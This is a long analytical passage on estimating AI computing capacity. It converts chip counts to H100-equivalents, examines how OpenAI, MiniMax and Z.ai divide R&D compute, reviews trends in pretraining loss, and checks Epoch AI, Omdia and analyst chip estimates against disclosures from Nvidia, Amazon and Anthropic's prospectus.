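The two definitions give nearly the same answer for most chips, but not for the B300, because Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed without raising its 8-bit speed. The B300 can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 60,000, or 3.8 H100e. Measured by its 8-bit speed of about 5,000 trillion operations a second, it is only 2.5 H100e.

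AI 2027 also leaves out any chip that scores below 4,000, which excludes the H20, with a score of about 2,400. Epoch AI's total includes the roughly 1 million H20s that Nvidia sold in fiscal 2025, which add about 160,000 H100e.

The factor for converting H100e back into FLOP also depends on the number format. For a 16-bit training run, the analyst should multiply by 989 trillion, even though Epoch AI's definition uses 1,979 trillion.

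### Why a fleet only sets a ceiling

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If all of them had worked on one training run for 90 days at 40% utilization, the run would have used 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. But OpenAI would have had to stop serving its users and cancel every experiment. Its chips are also spread over many sites, and links between sites are much slower than links within a site.

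The largest single site gives a lower and more realistic ceiling. At the same utilization, the roughly 510,000 H100e at Abilene in March 2026 could have performed about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. OpenAI could exceed that by connecting several sites, or fall far short by using part of Abilene for other work.

The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for training GPT-4.5 is about 63,000 chips running for 122 days. At 40% utilization, that comes to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of what OpenAI's whole fleet could have done in 90 days at the end of 2025.

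### How developers divide their computing

According to reports based on documents that OpenAI showed investors, the company's computing costs for 2024 were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. OpenAI amortized the research cost, spreading it over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumes two years, which would put 2024 spending on research computing at $2 billion and on research and development (R&D) computing, meaning training plus research, at $5 billion.

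Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced models OpenAI released between about April 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that cost, at about $390 million using the middle of each range. The final runs cost around $480 million in total, less than a tenth of R&D spending. The rest of that spending went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

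The documents were from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The amortization period is also a guess. If it was four years, R&D spending was $7 billion and the final runs' share was about 7%.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D computing costs when they prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong.

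| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The higher share could also mean that a company behind the leaders can copy what works and run fewer experiments, but Z.ai was behind too, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

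These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently. For example, if final runs take 10% of the spending at 40% utilization, and everything else runs at 20%, the final runs account for 18% of the FLOP.

Less information is available about other developers. Epoch AI says most of Anthropic's computing expenses in 2025 went to research and training, but doesn't give a separate figure for final training runs.

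#### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A developer's largest training run can shrink while its computing budget grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this happened at OpenAI in 2025. The company's R&D computing budget rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, but the final training run for GPT-5 was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5.

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. New reinforcement learning techniques then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

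OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to because that would have taken more experiments, training data and time, and rivals such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further growth would then require bigger runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has released GPT-6 but has not disclosed its training FLOP, so nobody outside the company can check this prediction.

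It is also unclear which computing to count toward a model's total. If a large model generates training data for a small one, an analyst could reasonably include or exclude the computing that trained the large model when calculating the small one's total.

### Inferring training plans from spending

AI 2027 derived its forecasts of future training runs from chip production, the leading developer's share of the chips, and how that developer would divide them among uses. In its scenario for late 2027, training runs take about 20% of the leader's computing, generating data takes another 20%, and experiments take 35%. This approach works only if chip purchases help predict later training runs.

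Large single sites are the best evidence that a company uses its chips for pretraining. A pretraining run needs chips that constantly exchange data, while a company can serve users from many smaller sites. Epoch AI's estimate of the GPT-4.5 cluster relies partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona.

But that estimate started from a model that OpenAI had already trained, and forecasting a training run from a data center is harder. Anthropic, for example, has rented SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 since May 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, according to Epoch AI, so it had an obvious need for chips to serve customers. Satellite images of Colossus 1 would not have shown the change of user or purpose.

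Company accounts don't report networking purchases in enough detail to help distinguish training from serving, even though training requires fast connections among a very large number of chips. Nvidia doesn't publish networking revenue by customer, and Alphabet groups networking with servers. A rack such as the NVL72 also comes with its own fast connections whether the buyer trains models or serves them.

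The timing of new capacity is a better guide to the size of training runs over several years than over one. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, close to the four- to fivefold annual growth in the computing used for the largest training runs, though there is little data on closed models after early 2025. Over a single year, the relationship can fail completely. For example, an analyst who scaled up GPT-4.5's training run in line with OpenAI's R&D budget would have wrongly expected GPT-5 to use 1.8 times as much computing.

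Most large computing purchases would also make sense for a company that only wanted to serve more users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half goes to R&D and a tenth of that to final training runs, the runs cost $2.5 billion. If training runs take 20% of the total, the share given in AI 2027, they cost $10 billion. The total alone gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

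#### Better methods and OpenAI's training-loss record

Better methods can also make a model more capable without a bigger pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did about equally well in pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending assumes that the extra training for early reasoning models, including a preview of o3, took 1 to 30% as much computing as training the underlying model.

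That comparison uses pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. A tester gives the model some text, records the probability it assigns to each correct next token (a word or part of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A lower loss means better predictions. Raising the probability of a correct token from 25% to 50%, for example, reduces the loss for that token from 1.39 to 0.69.

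In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed loss as a common measure that developers could use in shared safety standards. The paper reports results for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that it had kept out of their training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the record for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.156 means the model assigns about 17% more probability to the correct token, on a geometric average. METR's estimates of the speedup range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår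 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Changes in the loss of OpenAI's models could not have been predicted from its chip fleet, which grew roughly 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training. Loss then began to fall quickly. Scaling laws, which relate loss to computing, predict smaller and smaller gains from steady growth in computing, so OpenAI must also have changed its methods, the amount of computing it put into pretraining, or both.

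In a reply to METR in *gw's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for both, suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then expanded onto chips it already had. If so, the chips mattered, but their effect came long after OpenAI began paying for them. This explanation is plausible and needs no sudden breakthrough, though gw doesn't claim to know that it is true. A plot of loss against training FLOP, which Raschka would like to see, would help settle the question, but OpenAI's chart shows only dates.

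The break in the trend could also be partly a measurement problem. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which could hide some of the earlier progress and make the later fall look more sudden. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artifact, but notes that OpenAI admitted the test used little data.

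*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll, that curve also seems to have steepened in 2026, but less clearly. METR's and Epoch AI's broader capability indexes show no similar steepening. Loss measures only pretraining, while those indexes also reflect reinforcement learning and how well a model uses a long answer.

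Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much computing better methods save by training small models using the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly a halving every year, without any improvement in the chips.

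Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 60 million times less than the 200,000-chip example, and the compute saved by a better method can change with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a new design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer would need a large fleet to get the larger saving from such a method, so buying more chips isn't always an alternative to finding better methods.

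## How chip counts compared with the makers' later disclosures

Outsiders can rarely check an estimate of a training run, but chip makers have occasionally said how many chips they shipped. Outsiders can use these disclosures to check the first step of the estimate, which is working out the number of chips from company accounts.

A fair test of an estimate against a later disclosure must meet three conditions. The analyst must have published the estimate before the disclosure, because people who know the answer tend to stop looking for errors once their model gets close to it. Both figures must cover the same chips, places and dates. And the analyst can't have used the disclosure as an input. Few comparisons meet all three conditions. The disclosures are usually round numbers from speeches or press releases, and companies choose when to give them, probably when the numbers look good.

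### Nvidia's 7 million chips

On October 28, 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells so far and 4 million Hoppers in that generation's "entire life". In the transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October*, he also explains that each Blackwell package contains two GPUs. He was counting dies, so the 6 million were 3 million chips by the usual count of one chip per package. The Hopper figure needs no adjustment because each Hopper chip has one die.

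The difference between dies and chips is easy to miss. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns* (2025) relayed a comparison between 20 million units of the newer generations and 4 million Hoppers, which mixes the two. An analyst who read the 6 million figure as chips rather than dies would overcount by 3 million chips. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 7.5 million H100e, almost half of the roughly 16 million that makers had sold worldwide by then.

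Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers for the same period, which is 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15% too low. The total of 6.84 million is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million because the two errors largely offset each other. They don't offset each other in computing power, since a Blackwell is much faster than a Hopper. Using Nvidia's numbers instead would add about 850,000 H100e, or 5% of the world total.

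#### Why the Blackwell count was low

Rounding probably doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI's figure corresponds to 5.1 million dies, which Nvidia would have rounded to 5 million, and the head of a public company is more likely to round down than up.

Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but this can explain only part of its Blackwell undercount of 460,000 chips. The model counted 300,000 too many Hoppers, worth $7.7 billion at the 2025 average price of $25,600. At the model's average Blackwell price of about $39,400, that revenue would account for 195,000 more Blackwells.

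The price could also be too high. The model's Blackwell revenue comes to about $100 billion, so 3 million chips would average $33,400 each. That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200 and below its range for the GB300. HSBC's lower rack prices, after deducting networking, give about $29,600 per chip for the GB200 and, at $3 million a rack, $34,200 for the GB300. At those prices, the same revenue would imply 3.2 million chips, 7% too many. Actual prices seem to lie between HSBC's and Epoch AI's, somewhat closer to HSBC's.

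Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell chips than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI prices every chip as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but some customers bought B200s for ordinary eight-chip servers, and the B100 is cheaper still. Those chips are also slower, so the estimate would then be missing a smaller share of the computing power than of the chips.

The geographic scope of Huang's figures is also uncertain. He first said they excluded "China and Asia", then that they were "just the West", and then that they excluded China. Epoch AI assumes he meant only China. If they also excluded the rest of Asia, Nvidia's real Blackwell total was above 3 million and the model's error was more than 15%.

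#### The gap in Hopper revenue

The slide behind Huang's remarks also showed $100 billion in revenue from Hopper between 2023 and 2025, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025), which misprints the 4 million chips as four billion. Epoch AI gets about $126 billion by multiplying Nvidia's reported compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share in each quarter.

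Nvidia's round figures of $100 billion and 4 million Hoppers imply an average price of $25,000. At that price, Epoch AI's figure of $126 billion in Hopper revenue would mean about 5 million chips, which Nvidia would be unlikely to round to 4 million. At an average of $30,000, it would mean 4.2 million. The revenue gap and the chip count are therefore consistent only if Nvidia's $100 billion is a very loose rounding or Epoch AI's Hopper revenue includes something else.

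The model exceeds Nvidia's figures by $26 billion but by only 300,000 chips, or $87,000 a chip. Leaving out some customers wouldn't produce this pattern.

Epoch AI considers several items it might have mistakenly counted in its Hopper total, including server parts, software, A100s and L40s. None looks big enough to explain the discrepancy. L40 sales, for example, would have had to be close to $20 billion, many times what the only available forecast suggested.

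A later clarification suggests the gap is larger. Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA's CEO "Misspoke" About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*, reports that the $500 billion Huang projected for Blackwell and Rubin included networking. If the $100 billion for Hopper on the same chart did too, chips and servers made up only about $87 billion of it, based on networking's 13% share of data-center revenue over fiscal 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's $126 billion excludes networking, so the gap would be $39 billion.

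The same clarification doesn't establish the price of a Blackwell chip. Nvidia reportedly said that 30% of the $500 billion, or $150 billion, had already shipped. But its entire data-center revenue from February to October 2025 was $131.4 billion, and adding the $11 billion that Blackwell had brought in before then gives only $142.4 billion. Zuhair puts the shipped part at $100 billion, which is only 20% of $500 billion. Dividing the $100 billion and $150 billion figures by 3 million chips and deducting 18% for networking gives a range of about $27,000 to $41,000 a chip.

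#### Why this is only a partial test

Epoch AI used Huang's speech in preparing its chip sales data, which it launched more than two months later, in January 2026. It raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of the disclosure. The higher prices lowered its chip count and brought it closer to Nvidia's.

The size of this effect is uncertain because Epoch AI also raised the prices to allow for server sales. As a rough guide, SemiAnalysis put the average Hopper price at $24,000 in 2024. Using that price instead of $28,200 for fiscal 2025 would add about 470,000 chips, for a total of nearly 4.8 million. The estimate would then be 19% above the disclosed figure instead of 8%.

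The Blackwell comparison is more informative because Epoch AI doesn't list the disclosure among its reasons for the Blackwell price range, and it published the 15% shortfall without adjusting the model to remove it. The shortfall suggests that a careful revenue model can be wrong by at least 15% for a new product, even with good data on revenue and the product mix.

### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon provides the best test because the estimate came before the disclosure and covered almost the same thing. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On February 5, Amazon (2026) announced that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Allowing 10% either way for the date and the meaning of "landed" still leaves the ratio between 1.6 and 2.

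The excess of 1.1 million chips was equivalent to about 730,000 H100s. That is about 5% of the world total that Epoch AI announced the same month, but it nearly doubled the estimate for Amazon's own chips.

The Indiana and Mississippi campuses had about 1.03 million chips. That is 41% of all Trainium2s if the total was 2.5 million, as estimated, and 74% if Amazon's figure is correct. Both percentages are close to the limits of Epoch AI's assumptions, which allow a range of 42% to 77%. The simplest explanation is that Epoch AI greatly overestimated how many chips Amazon had at other sites.

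But the campus count may also have been too high. In the February announcement, Amazon said Project Rainier had "500,000+" Trainium2 chips. Amazon often uses that name for the Indiana campus alone, where Epoch AI estimated 714,000 in late December. If Indiana had 500,000 and Mississippi 320,000, together they had 820,000. Dividing that by 58%, the middle of Epoch AI's share assumptions, gives 1.41 million, almost exactly Amazon's figure.

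This match could be a coincidence. "500,000+" is a minimum, and Amazon had already announced nearly 500,000 in October, so it may have been repeating an old number. However, Amazon had planned to reach 1 million at the site by the end of 2025, and it would probably have said so if it had.

Epoch AI says most of its 90% intervals extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An interval that wide around 2.5 million would have run from about 1.7 to 3.8 million, which excludes the true figure of 1.4 million. The interval Epoch AI now shows for its campus model includes 1.4 million, but it has a lower median, and Epoch AI presented it after Amazon's announcement. To its credit, Epoch AI kept a record of the original error on its methodology page.

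#### A better forecast from a year earlier

Morgan Stanley came much closer in February 2025, when it forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding a quarter as many for 2024, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate, gives 1.375 million, within 2% of Amazon's figure.

Morgan Stanley's forecast was accurate partly by luck. It covered packaged chips, some of which would have reached Amazon only in 2026, and Amazon could have changed its orders during the year. But packaging allocations cover all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so Morgan Stanley didn't have to guess how many were outside the two campuses.

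### Omdia's counts

Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold about 500,000 H100s in the quarter to October 2023, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* (2023). PC Gamer considered this plausible because H100s cost $20,000 to $40,000 each, so 500,000 would bring in $10 billion to $20 billion, and Nvidia had reported data-center revenue of $14.5 billion. This is a very weak check, because at those prices any count from about 360,000 to 725,000 would also have fit the reported revenue.

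A stricter check suggests that Omdia's number was too high. Subtracting networking and software at typical rates for that year leaves about $11.5 billion of hardware revenue. At Epoch AI's average 2023 price of $30,700, that would cover about 375,000 chips, even if Nvidia had sold only H100s and H800s. Omdia's 500,000 would require an average price of $23,000. That is close to SemiAnalysis's price for a bare chip, but some of the revenue came from A100s, which Nvidia was still selling.

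Omdia's 2024 counts, which already looked low for Microsoft and Meta, are also lower than a figure from Nvidia. In March 2025, Huang showed a slide with the number of Blackwell GPUs that the top four US cloud companies had taken that year, 3.6 million. Manufacturing Dive (2025) reports that this was nearly triple the number of Hoppers sold in 2024, so the Hopper figure must have been a little over 1.2 million. That figure presumably covers the same four companies, since Nvidia's total Hopper sales were about twice as high.

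Omdia's 2024 counts for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle add up to 975,000, about 20% less than the slide implies. If Nvidia counted Meta instead of Oracle, Omdia's total is 1.07 million, which is still too low. (The 3.6 million Blackwells can't have been deliveries. Even as 1.8 million two-die chips, they would have cost about $67 billion, far more than Nvidia could have earned from Blackwell by March. They were probably orders, and the Hopper figure could include some orders too.)

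Omdia's two sets of numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 150,000 H100s in a single quarter of 2023 but only 224,000 Hoppers in all of 2024, when Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled. Its estimates for Microsoft were 150,000 in the same 2023 quarter and only 485,000 in all of 2024. The errors seem to run in opposite directions, so multiplying all of Omdia's counts by the same factor wouldn't correct them.

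Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024. This estimate can't be checked against Amazon's disclosure because it combines several products, and Amazon has disclosed a total only for Trainium2.

### Unit counts published in 2026

Amazon was the most forthcoming of the big US chip designers in 2026. In its April results, Amazon (2026) said it had landed over 2.1 million AI chips in the previous 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. That implies at least about 1.05 million Trainium chips, but the figure isn't broken down by generation. Amazon (2026) also said Trainium3 had started shipping at the beginning of the year.

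The minimum is consistent with Epoch AI's timeline. If Amazon kept receiving Trainium chips at the rate estimated for late 2025, it got about 1.2 million in the 12 months to March 2026. The rest of the 2.1 million is harder to explain. If Amazon accounted for 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it bought roughly 350,000 to 410,000 Nvidia chips that year. Adding those to the Trainium chips gives about 1.6 million, which is half a million short of the 2.1 million.

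Trainium deliveries may have jumped in early 2026, or Amazon may have bought more from Nvidia than Epoch AI estimates. Amazon's announcement doesn't define "chip", so the company may also have counted each Blackwell as two GPUs, as Huang does. That would account for most of the gap.

In July, Amazon (2026) highlighted annualized revenue of over $25 billion for its chip business, but not the number of chips. That revenue can't be converted into a count of Trainiums because the business also includes Graviton CPUs. In October, Andy Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million a year. April's figure works out to one every 15 seconds, so the pace had hardly changed, although installing chips isn't quite the same as receiving them and the newer chips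 are faster.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have updated its count since its October 2025 presentation, which projected 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, or 10 million chips if it again counted each die as a GPU. In March 2026, Huang projected at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026). Without prices and a product mix, that figure is of little use for estimating the number of chips.

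Cambricon's annual report allows a small test of analysts' estimates for 2024. The company made 127,673 units in 2025, 409.84% more than the year before, which implies about 25,000 in 2024. Independent estimates of Siyuan 590 shipments that year were 25,000 to 26,000. But the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products, and the company sold about 38,900 units in 2024, so many must have come from stock. The figures match only if nearly all the units made that year were Siyuan 590s. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of them, or 80% of the total. That is in line with the largest customer's share of revenue, which supports the estimates.

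By mid-2026, Google had still not disclosed TPU volumes, and Epoch AI was basing its estimates for AMD on revenue and those for Huawei on outside analysts. Those three companies supplied about 30% of the new computing power from the five largest makers in late 2025. Epoch AI revised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% in January 2026, which suggests that the errors for these companies could easily be larger than for Nvidia.

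### The results

The first row of the table is the fairest test. Epoch AI says it is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, and the errors are consistent with that order. Only one row has a published interval, and Epoch AI presented it after the disclosure, so there is no good evidence yet on whether its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Estimate | Estimated chips | Disclosed chips | Ratio | Fair test? | Did the interval hold the disclosed figure? |
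|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, Epoch AI, January 2026 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.79 | Yes | Interval unknown; one of the usual width would have missed |
| Trainium2, Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast plus 2024 production | 1.38 million | 1.4 million | 0.98 | Mostly; it covers packaging, not delivery | No interval |
| Blackwell to October 2025, Epoch AI | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 | Partly; published after the disclosure | No interval for the total |
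| Hopper to October 2025, Epoch AI | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 | Weak; the disclosure influenced the prices | No interval for the total |
| Hoppers at four US cloud companies in 2024, Omdia | 975,000 | Just over 1.2 million | About 0.8 | Partly; the slide may include orders | No interval |
| H100s in the quarter to October 2023, Omdia | 500,000 | None; revenue suggests about 375,000 | About 1.3 | No; there is no unit count | No interval |
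| Siyuan 590 in 2024, several analysts | 25,000–26,000 | About 25,000, all products | 1.00–1.04 | Partly; the figures cover different products | No interval |
| Trainium2, Epoch AI's current campus model | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 1.36 | No; presented after the disclosure | Yes, near the bottom of 1.3–2.7 million |

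## How company estimates and forecasts compared with later filings

Chip makers sometimes disclose how many chips they have shipped, but the companies that use the chips mostly disclose amounts of electrical power or money. Testing an estimate for a single company therefore nearly always requires converting between chips and power or money, and the result may depend more on the conversion than on the accuracy of the estimate.

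### Estimates for the end of 2024

*Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), an early attempt published by Epoch AI in October 2024, divided Nvidia's sales among its customers and took Google's TPU capacity from industry analysis. It estimated what each company owned, and OpenAI rented its chips, so OpenAI's later power figures can't be used to check the estimates. It also measured H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed. Epoch AI now uses 8-bit speed, which halves the H100-equivalent value of any older chip that is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

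AI 2027 is easier to test because its compute forecast, from April 2025, includes estimates for both owners and users of compute at the end of 2024. OpenAI didn't publish its power record until 2026, so the forecast couldn't have drawn on it.

| Company, end of 2024 | AI 2027 | Later figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 460,000 H100e | 384,000, from its power capacity of 0.6 gigawatts | 1.2 |
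| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000, from its reported spending | 1.7 |
| Meta | 1.1 million | 0.82 million, from chip sales; Meta's own goal was 0.6 million | 1.3 or 1.8 |
| Google | 1.8 million | 1.35 million, from chip sales | 1.3 |

AI 2027 overestimated in all four cases, though the later figures are also estimates, except for Meta's goal. These later estimates come from Epoch AI. For Meta and Google, they are Epoch AI's totals for the end of 2025 divided by that year's growth.

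AI 2027 attributed much of Anthropic's computing to a recently added cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips. But Epoch AI's breakdown of Amazon's later disclosure puts the total for all of 2024 at only about 300,000 Trainium2s, or roughly 200,000 H100 equivalents. AI 2027 seems to have counted a planned cluster as a finished one.

Meta's goal and the estimate based on sales may be compatible. If about three quarters of the 0.82 million H100e were running, the share Epoch AI assumes for a year later, Meta had 0.62 million in use. Meta never confirmed that it reached the goal.

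For Microsoft, only estimates can be compared. AI 2027 put Microsoft's share at 13% of the world total, or 1.1 million H100e. Scaling up Meta's goal in proportion to the two companies' shares of Nvidia's revenue gives 750,000 to 900,000. The purchases estimated earlier for Nvidia's fiscal 2025 (640,000 Hoppers and about 70,000 Blackwells) come to roughly 820,000 H100e. Adding the 150,000 H100s that Omdia counted in one quarter of 2023 brings the total close to 1 million, which is between the two estimates.

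OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion also looks high for the amount of computing its power record implies. The record implies that its fleet grew from about 100,000 H100e to 384,000 during 2024, an average of around 213,000 if growth was steady. AI 2027 estimated an average of 250,000 from reports of OpenAI's costs. With 213,000 H100e, the bill works out to $3.64 an hour for each, while Epoch AI assumes $1.50 to $2.50 for Anthropic in the same year. Either OpenAI's bill covered a lot besides chips or its power figures leave out some of the computing it paid for.

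### Anthropic's prospectus

Epoch AI released its estimates for individual developers on September 3, 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus was public, so it relied on press figures for Anthropic's spending. Reuters reported on a draft of the prospectus in late September, and Anthropic made the document public on October 26. By November 17, Anthropic had filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The prospectus is a good test of the press figures.

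Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on "compute and infrastructure" in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' reporting cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives $8.9 billion for the first half, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter.

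| Period | Earlier press figure | Prospectus | Press figure ÷ prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | 1.02 |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 0.93 |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $3 billion | $3.3 billion | 0.91 |

The press figures were close to those in the later filings. Some of the gap for 2025 may be a difference in definitions, since "compute and infrastructure" sounds broader than the cloud computing that the press described. Epoch AI had allowed for an error of 20% either way in the figures for 2024 and 2025, and the gaps in both years were smaller than that.

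The filed numbers change Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024 by only about 2%. They matter more for the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e looked too high for what Anthropic was reportedly spending. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, $3.3 billion would rent an average of 900,000 H100e for the first quarter of 2026. If the fleet was growing fourfold a year, like Anthropic's spending, it would have been about 760,000 H100e at the start of the quarter.

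This is still slightly below 840,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval. A price of $1.53 would put the figure at the bottom of the interval, and $1.08 would put it at the median. Both prices are possible for a fleet with so many Trainium chips and TPUs, so the prospectus doesn't refute the estimate, but it makes the lower half of the interval look more likely than the upper half.

Later quarters are less useful for this kind of check because the third-quarter bill includes expensive short-term capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that this capacity cost $5 billion, more than the whole increase in the bill. An analyst who kept the price constant would miss this effect and conclude that the fleet had grown 77% in three months.

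#### Future commitments

Outside estimates of Anthropic's future spending were much less accurate. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* totaled three announced deals at about $145 billion, with $100 billion for Amazon's and up to $45 billion for SpaceX's. It counted nothing for the third, with Google and Broadcom, because the only available figure was 3.5 gigawatts, with no price. On September 6, Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the announced commitments above $180 billion.

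Anthropic had signed far more by then. According to Global Data Center Hub, on June 30 the company had $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started and $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments. The leases alone were 1.8 times Allmind's figure. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some obligations twice.

Published totals from Anthropic's prospectus range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because it kept signing contracts and partly because the totals cover different things. Dina's $518 billion covers six partners. Forlini's $542 billion to $567 billion includes $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its own table of commitments. Forlini also says Anthropic signed $417 billion of the total on December 31, 2025. That is almost certainly a mistake, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only $54.6 billion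 of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't begun.

In early November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or can be terminated. That leaves about three quarters as firm obligations.

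A week later, Anthropic raised its total compute commitments to $900.9 billion. The payment dates are more useful than the total for estimating how much computing it will have soon. Only $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and about half of the total is due after 2030. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $70.7 billion would rent an average of 5.4 million H100e for the year. This is close to Dylan Patel's forecast that Anthropic would have over 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would be around 5 million H100e at 1,000 per megawatt. The comparison is rough because some of the money is for other things and Anthropic can still order more.

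Anthropic has also begun leasing chips directly for data centers run by its partners. Forlini puts the payments at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, while Dina gives $161.2 billion for equipment leases tied to Broadcom. If these are the same leases, interest of about 9% a year would explain the difference. In that case, dividing the larger figure by a chip price would overstate the number of chips by 29%.

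### SpaceX and OpenAI

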